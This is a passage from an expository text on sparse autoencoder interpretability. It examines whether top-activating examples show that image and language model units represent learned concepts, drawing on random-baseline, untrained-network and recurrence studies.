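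A program can even name a concept that is missing from the probing dataset. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a test with CIFAR-100, a set of small images with no dogs or birds. The method gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Because it chooses from a list of candidate words, loosely related images can be enough for it to pick the right one. A person describing what the top images have in common is unlikely to name a dog breed if none of them shows a dog.

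*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a language model unit labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that turned out to track Italian concepts on another dataset. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varies the text collection, among other choices in automatic labelling, and notes that the collection also determines which units can be scored. Average scores from two collections therefore describe partly different sets of units.

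A proper comparison for images would test each label on the other dataset as well as compare the wording. Labels with different wording can mean the same thing, as "sofa" and "couch" do, while "zebra" and "stripes" may predict the same activations in one dataset and different ones in another. *LatentDiff* (2026) measures how much each unit's distribution of activations differs between two image datasets, to find concepts that one of them lacks. Units with large differences are good ones to examine first, because their labels may not transfer.

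### Duplicates and held-out images

Near-duplicate images make a pattern look better supported than it is. If three of the five top images are crops of the same photograph, the viewer has seen only three independent examples, and everything in that photograph appears to be part of the concept. Collections of web images or video frames often contain such copies.

Duplicates also weaken tests on new images. Suppose a label fits 60 percent of new images, but 30 percent of the test images are near-copies of those used to write it, and the label fits all of these. The measured fit is then 72 percent. Near-copies have similar activations, so they rank close together. A researcher who writes a label from some ranks and tests it on the ranks in between is therefore likely to put near-copies of the same image in both sets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of language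 models, uses separate texts for writing and testing explanations. For its classifiers, it also removes duplicates, including test texts that appear in the training set.

The dictionary's training set is usually larger than a held-out set, so searching it can turn up stronger activations and gives more chances to find a rare concept. But a unit can learn to respond only to a few repeated training images, and searching those same images would make it seem to represent a general concept. Top images from a held-out set are better evidence that the concept recurs. A researcher can get both benefits by writing the label from training images and testing it on held-out ones.

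*SCALE* (2026) ranks small tiles of cancer tissue by each unit's activation and averages the full SAE codes of the top tiles to make a target for editing other slides. It takes all the tiles from the SAE's training partition, which is reasonable here because it keeps the later test slides from influencing the targets. Showing that each unit represents the same kind of tissue in new patients would require top tiles from patients outside that partition.

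### Birds and medical scans

A specialist collection can produce finer labels, because viewers notice more than the main object. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the top images of one unit show several kinds of gull, and those of another show birds with white throats and black eyes. A viewer using a general collection might have labelled both units "birds". But a collection of bird images can't show whether the second unit also responds to white shirt collars.

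In medicine, a mistaken label could affect a patient's treatment. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron that supposedly represents cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to one hospital's markings on its X-rays. If most of the cloudy lungs in the collection come from that hospital, the top images will support the wrong label. Scans from a second hospital would show that the label is wrong, just as striped shirts do for "zebra". *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) gives a vision-language model the top scans along with their metadata. The metadata can supply useful context but could also lead the model to name a property that the unit doesn't respond to.

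In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and Buck (2025) trained a dictionary on more than 40,000 images of single blood cells, then applied it to images of bone marrow. Medical experts confirmed that it identified relevant features of the bone marrow cells. This is encouraging for transfer between related collections, though both consist of cells under a microscope.

### Labels that name their dataset

A label that fails on other images can still be true and useful for the dataset that produced it. In the wildlife collection, 500 of the 505 photographs that strongly activate the stripe unit show zebras, so "zebra" is right for 99 percent of them. A ranger who used the label to find zebras in more photographs from the same reserves would make few errors. But it would be wrong to claim that the network represents zebras with this unit, or to use the unit to find zebras in street photographs. Ramaswamy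 and colleagues similarly conclude that explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probing dataset.

This defence works only if the label is reported with its dataset. Readers may assume that a label such as "Unit 812: zebra" holds everywhere. A fuller entry would include the collection and split searched, the number of images, the ranking rule, any filtering or removal of duplicates, and whether the dictionary was trained on the same images. It would also list the activations of the top images, preferably beside the unit's highest known activation on any dataset, because a top image at a tenth of that level suggests that the collection lacks the unit's main concept. People can also deliberately manipulate top examples, so a label that others will rely on needs at least one test on images that its author did not choose.

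## Whether coherent top examples show that a unit is meaningful

Random directions and untrained networks can also produce top images that match, so a label can be accurate for its dataset even if the network never learned the unit it describes. Researchers often conclude from matching images that the network learned a concept and the dictionary found it, but how strongly the images support that conclusion depends on how often random directions and untrained networks produce matches too.

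Suppose half of a dictionary's units represent something the network learned and half are arbitrary directions, and that 90 percent of the learned units have coherent top images. If only 10 percent of the arbitrary directions do, a unit with coherent top images has a 90 percent chance of being a learned one, up from 50 percent. If 60 percent of the arbitrary directions do, the chance rises only to 60 percent.

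### Random directions in a trained network

This doubt is older than sparse units. A 2014 study of image classifiers ranked held-out images in two ways. With $\phi(x)$ for the activation vector of image $x$ in the last feature layer, the top image in each ranking is:

$$x_{\text{neuron}} = \arg\max_x\; \phi(x) \cdot \mathbf{e}_i \qquad\qquad x_{\text{random}} = \arg\max_x\; \phi(x) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

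The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ picks out neuron $i$, while $\mathbf{v}$ is a random direction that mixes all the neurons. The top images for random directions had as much in common as the top images for single neurons. The researchers concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations and that individual neurons have no special status. However, they judged this by looking at example images and did not measure how often each kind of direction gave a coherent set.

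Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion in BERT partly by the fact that similar inputs have similar vectors, and this explanation also applies here. Suppose the scores along a random direction follow a normal distribution and the top image scores 4 standard deviations above the mean. An image whose vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the top image's vector will score 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, which is in about the top 0.07 percent.

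*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) later reported that the directions of ordinary neurons match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes many interpretable neurons that emerge during training. Both findings are compatible with the 2014 result, since a random direction can have similar-looking top images without matching any concept that people have labelled.

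### Units from untrained networks

A random direction in a trained network still benefits from the network's training. To remove that benefit, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

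| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Randomised, including embeddings | replaced all weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | did the same but kept the trained vectors for individual tokens |
| Step 0 | used the model as it was before any training |
| Control | kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

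For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 units and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label from each unit's activating texts. The same model then used the labels in a marked-words test like Neuronpedia's. They scored the model's judgements by the chance that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The control scored close to 0.5, so the test is not so easy that any unit passes. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as models grew. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that such scores separate trained models from random ones, so the overlap does not occur in every model.

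The units differed more than their scores did. Many units from the randomised models fired on a single word or part of a word. One responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, training devices or running shoes. Another responded to "lat" in a web address for the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. These top examples are coherent, and a label such as "the word 'trainers'" would be accurate, but the units show no sign of distinguishing one meaning from another.

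Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in the randomised models but increased in later layers of the trained model, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. Only the trained model had units that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels. Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as evidence of learning. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one, and they concede that some units of trained models clearly reflect learned computation.

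They suggest that the structure was already in the text. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives:

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ has not, so an SAE can find units that fire on the same inputs as before. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments these seemed to make the activations even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes.

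If this explanation is right, random networks should do worse when the interesting concepts are not visible in the raw input. In chess, for example, a fork depends on how several pieces are placed. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. For images, an untrained network could yield coherent units for colours and simple textures, but probably not for dog breeds. A coherent row of blue patches would then be weaker evidence of learning than a coherent row of spaniels in different poses.

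### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. Their main experiments also used language models, and the figures below are for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the direction that each unit adds to the reconstruction is random and never changes.
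- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can change during training, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a unit are random and never change. Training sets only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

The best baseline scored almost as well as the fully trained SAE on three common tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 top examples, then used it to predict which of 100 texts activated the unit. Its accuracy was 0.87 for the baseline (0.88 elsewhere in the paper) and 0.90 for the trained SAE. For probing, a classifier used the single most informative unit to detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment. It scored 0.69 with the baseline and 0.72 with the trained SAE, where guessing would give 0.50. For editing, the researchers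 changed units to alter one fact without altering others, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

The headline figures use the best baseline for each test, so no single baseline achieved all of these results. The table shows the three baselines separately for one type of SAE, and the share of activation variance that each dictionary reconstructs.

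| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the training three times and compared the results across layers, models and types of SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though the differences were often small.

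The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on interpretability, is also less random than it sounds, because each unit can learn a great deal within the limit on how far its direction may move from its starting point. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept direction at right angles to that starting point. A random direction in the 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given concept direction.

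The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline here because the encoder determines which inputs become the top examples. This baseline is close to a repeat of the 2014 experiment, with sparse firing added. About 30 percent of its units had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, while label accuracy for the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Random directions can therefore produce units that are easy to label, but much less reliably than learned directions. The result is weaker evidence against relying on top examples than the headline comparison suggests.

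### Recovering known directions

Nobody knows a real network's correct directions in advance, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point combined about 20 of these directions. The researchers gave four types of SAE the right number of units and the right sparsity, then checked how many of the true directions each found.

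When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real data, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent, while the fourth, top-K, recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, top-K recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct its inputs fairly well even when most of its units are wrong.

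How often this happens depends heavily on the artificial data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used data with 768 dimensions, about 60 directions active at a time, and all directions equally frequent. The average cosine between a standard SAE's units and their matched directions was 0.98 with about 3,000 true directions, but fell to 0.37 with about 12,000. These experiments show that recovery can fail badly, but not how often it does in practice, because nobody knows which setting is closest to a real image model.

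### Tests on image models

Korznikov and colleagues also made a smaller comparison with images, using trained SAEs for four layers of CLIP and copies of them with random weights. They looked at images that activated rare units to different degrees. Some trained units in two of the layers were clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference was not always sharp. They judged the images only by eye, so the comparison does not show how many units of each kind were coherent.

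*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, provides a more systematic test for images. It uses human-labelled photographs of birds (CUB) and everyday scenes (COCO). For each concept, a program finds the unit whose firing best matches the labels, measured by F1. The program can also build a group of up to three units, adding one at a time to cover images that the others miss.

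A match could still come from something that occurs alongside the concept. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In the bird pairs, a solid breast might become spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the pairs of everyday scenes, one kind of object disappears. After filtering out failed edits, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

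They then measured whether the matched units switched on and off as expected. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in firing for units matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change for units matched to the removed one. The score is:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose 100 pairs replace a solid breast with a spotted one. The unit for spots switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. The unit for solid breasts switches off in 40 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30. The score is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85. A unit that responded to the background would contribute nothing, even if it matched the labels well.

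Klotz and colleagues applied these measures and three existing ones to trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, all for CLIP.

| Measure | What it measures | Did it separate trained SAEs from the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | similarity of activating images | barely, in either collection |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | how well units predict known attributes | only in everyday scenes |
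| CKNNA | whether images keep the same neighbours | no, the untrained SAE scored higher than trained ones |
| Matching with human labels | agreement between firing and labels | yes |
| TAPAScore | response to a change in one attribute | yes, the others fell to near zero |

The MS result is the most direct support for the sceptics in image models, since MS measures coherence. Earlier work found that sparse units have much higher MS than neurons, but an untrained SAE is sparse too, so part of that advantage may come from sparse firing and not from having learned the right directions. However, Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over whole dictionaries, which could hide a minority of very coherent learned units. MS also failed to track the AIS, so the score itself may be flawed.

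The successful measures also have limits. A unit may represent something real that nobody labelled, such as a type of lighting, and would then have no match. The edited pictures are imperfect too. When the researchers checked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected 10.7 percent.

Larger dictionaries did not reliably improve the results. Klotz and colleagues tested sizes from 128 to 4,096 units. Even an untrained SAE matches human labels better as it grows, because a larger pool contains more accidental matches. They therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score. In everyday scenes, the adjusted match levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 units. TAPAScore then declined in larger dictionaries for three of the four types of SAE, although one of these declined only at 4,096. In the bird collection, top-K units matched the labels increasingly well up to a dictionary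 size of 2,048, but their response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Accidental matches are also a problem for anyone who searches a very large dictionary for a unit with a convincing row of images.

### Whether the same unit appears again

If a unit reflects something in the network, another SAE trained on the same activations should learn it too. Choi and colleagues trained each SAE three times from different random starting points. They matched units across runs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. They did this for CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, with several dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity.

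For the six existing types of SAE, matched units from different runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, but units varied widely. In one CLIP dictionary of 12,288 units, a standard SAE had only about 4,000 whose average similarity to their counterparts was above 0.7. In the examples that Choi and colleagues show for top-K SAEs, poorly matched units respond to unrelated images in different runs. A researcher who looked at only one run could find a coherent row of images and name the unit without learning that a second run had no such unit.

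Choi and colleagues trace much of this inconsistency to the encoder, which estimates all activations in a single step. Their alternative solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. It raised the average cosine to 0.84 and the number of consistent units in the CLIP dictionary to about 9,000. Despite being more consistent, its units detected known classes only about as well as those of other methods.

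Recurrence across training runs is useful evidence because it can help identify units that are accidents of training. In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also recovered more of the true directions (correlation 0.90). But recurrence doesn't show that the network learned a concept. If the images contain a strong pattern that even random weights preserve, SAEs trained on an untrained network might find it every time. Choi and colleagues tested only trained networks, so their results don't rule this out.

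### One concept divided among several units

A unit can recur and have coherent top images but represent only part of what its label suggests. Choi and colleagues describe a standard SAE unit that responds broadly to beer bottles and related objects. Their own method found five units with similar directions, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. One golden retriever unit in a small dictionary also corresponded to six units in a larger one, which responded to details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. A viewer could label many of these units "golden retriever" from their top images without realising that each represents only part of the dog.

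The division can also follow no meaningful boundary. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show units whose activation maps have holes inside the object they are supposed to cover, while other units fire on the missing patches. They argue that SAE training makes this likely because it treats every patch separately. Let $H$ hold the activation vectors of all patches in an image, $Z$ the unit activations and $D$ the dictionary. For any reordering $P$ of the patches, the training loss satisfies:

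$$\mathcal{L}(PZ, D; PH) = \mathcal{L}(Z, D; H)$$

Scrambling the patches of a lawn therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss does not reward a unit for covering neighbouring patches of grass. In DINOv2, however, neighbouring patches have related activations, and a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than random patches from the same image do.

Suppose grass covers 100 patches and three units fire on 40, 30 and 20 of them, without overlapping or firing on anything else. Each unit's top images show grass, so "grass" accurately describes what each one fires on. But the largest unit alone has an F1 of only 0.57 as a grass detector, compared with 0.95 for all three together. One unit's top images can't reveal the other two units. A heat map might show the grass patches that the unit misses, but the viewer would still have to search the rest of the dictionary for the units that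 fire on them.

Mencattini and colleagues changed the SAE so that some units take information from neighbouring patches while others represent local detail. They tested it on DINOv2 with photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each class of object, they compared the best single unit with a classifier trained on the labels. The best top-K units reached 57.5 percent of the classifier's F1, and the new method raised this to 65.4 percent but made reconstruction less accurate. Klotz and colleagues also found that small groups of units matched human labels better than single units did. Concepts are therefore split across units often enough to measure, although some groups may combine several useful concepts instead of reuniting the parts of one.

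### The reply to the sceptics

Coherence that comes from structure in the data can still support an accurate label. Photographs of beaches share colours, shapes and objects, so almost any reasonable way of representing images will place many of them close together. If a random direction fires on beaches and rarely on anything else, "beach" accurately describes when it fires. A researcher could use that unit to find beach photographs even though training never produced it. The baselines mainly cast doubt on one of the three claims a label can make, that the network itself uses this direction to represent the concept.

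A concept found in an untrained network can also matter in a trained one. The word "papers", for example, is in the text before any training, and a language model needs to keep track of it. Finding a "papers" unit in both networks shows that the unit is not evidence of learning, but top examples cannot show whether the trained network uses it.

The sceptics have a stronger case when researchers use coherent examples, or high average scores, to argue that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of such evaluations, not as a judgement on SAEs. Units from trained networks can still pass stricter tests. When Ferrando and colleagues labelled units by steering, for example, the labels scored well above those for random directions of the same length.

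### Comparisons that would settle the dispute

For image models, a decisive experiment would compare units from an SAE on a trained network, units from an SAE on an untrained copy of that network, and random directions in the trained network. The researchers would set thresholds so that all three sets fired on similar shares of the images, since rarity alone can make top images look coherent. The same people or model would label every unit without knowing its source, and the researchers would then check the labels with the prediction test proposed earlier for human viewers.

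If the untrained network scored as well as the trained one, coherence would come mainly from the images. If it scored badly but random directions in the trained network scored well, coherence would depend on the network's training rather than the SAE's choice of directions. If the learned units clearly outscored both, that would support the usual reading of top examples. The results should include the full range of scores as well as averages, because Heap and colleagues found the clearest signs of learning in a subset of units.

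To show that the network uses a unit, the researchers would also have to check that the unit recurs in other training runs and that changing it affects the output more specifically than changing a random direction by the same amount. They could use edited pictures like those of Klotz and colleagues to test whether the unit responds to the named attribute. Much of this could become routine. For example, a dictionary's publisher could run a few thousand random directions through the same labelling test and report, beside each unit's score, the share of random directions that scored higher.
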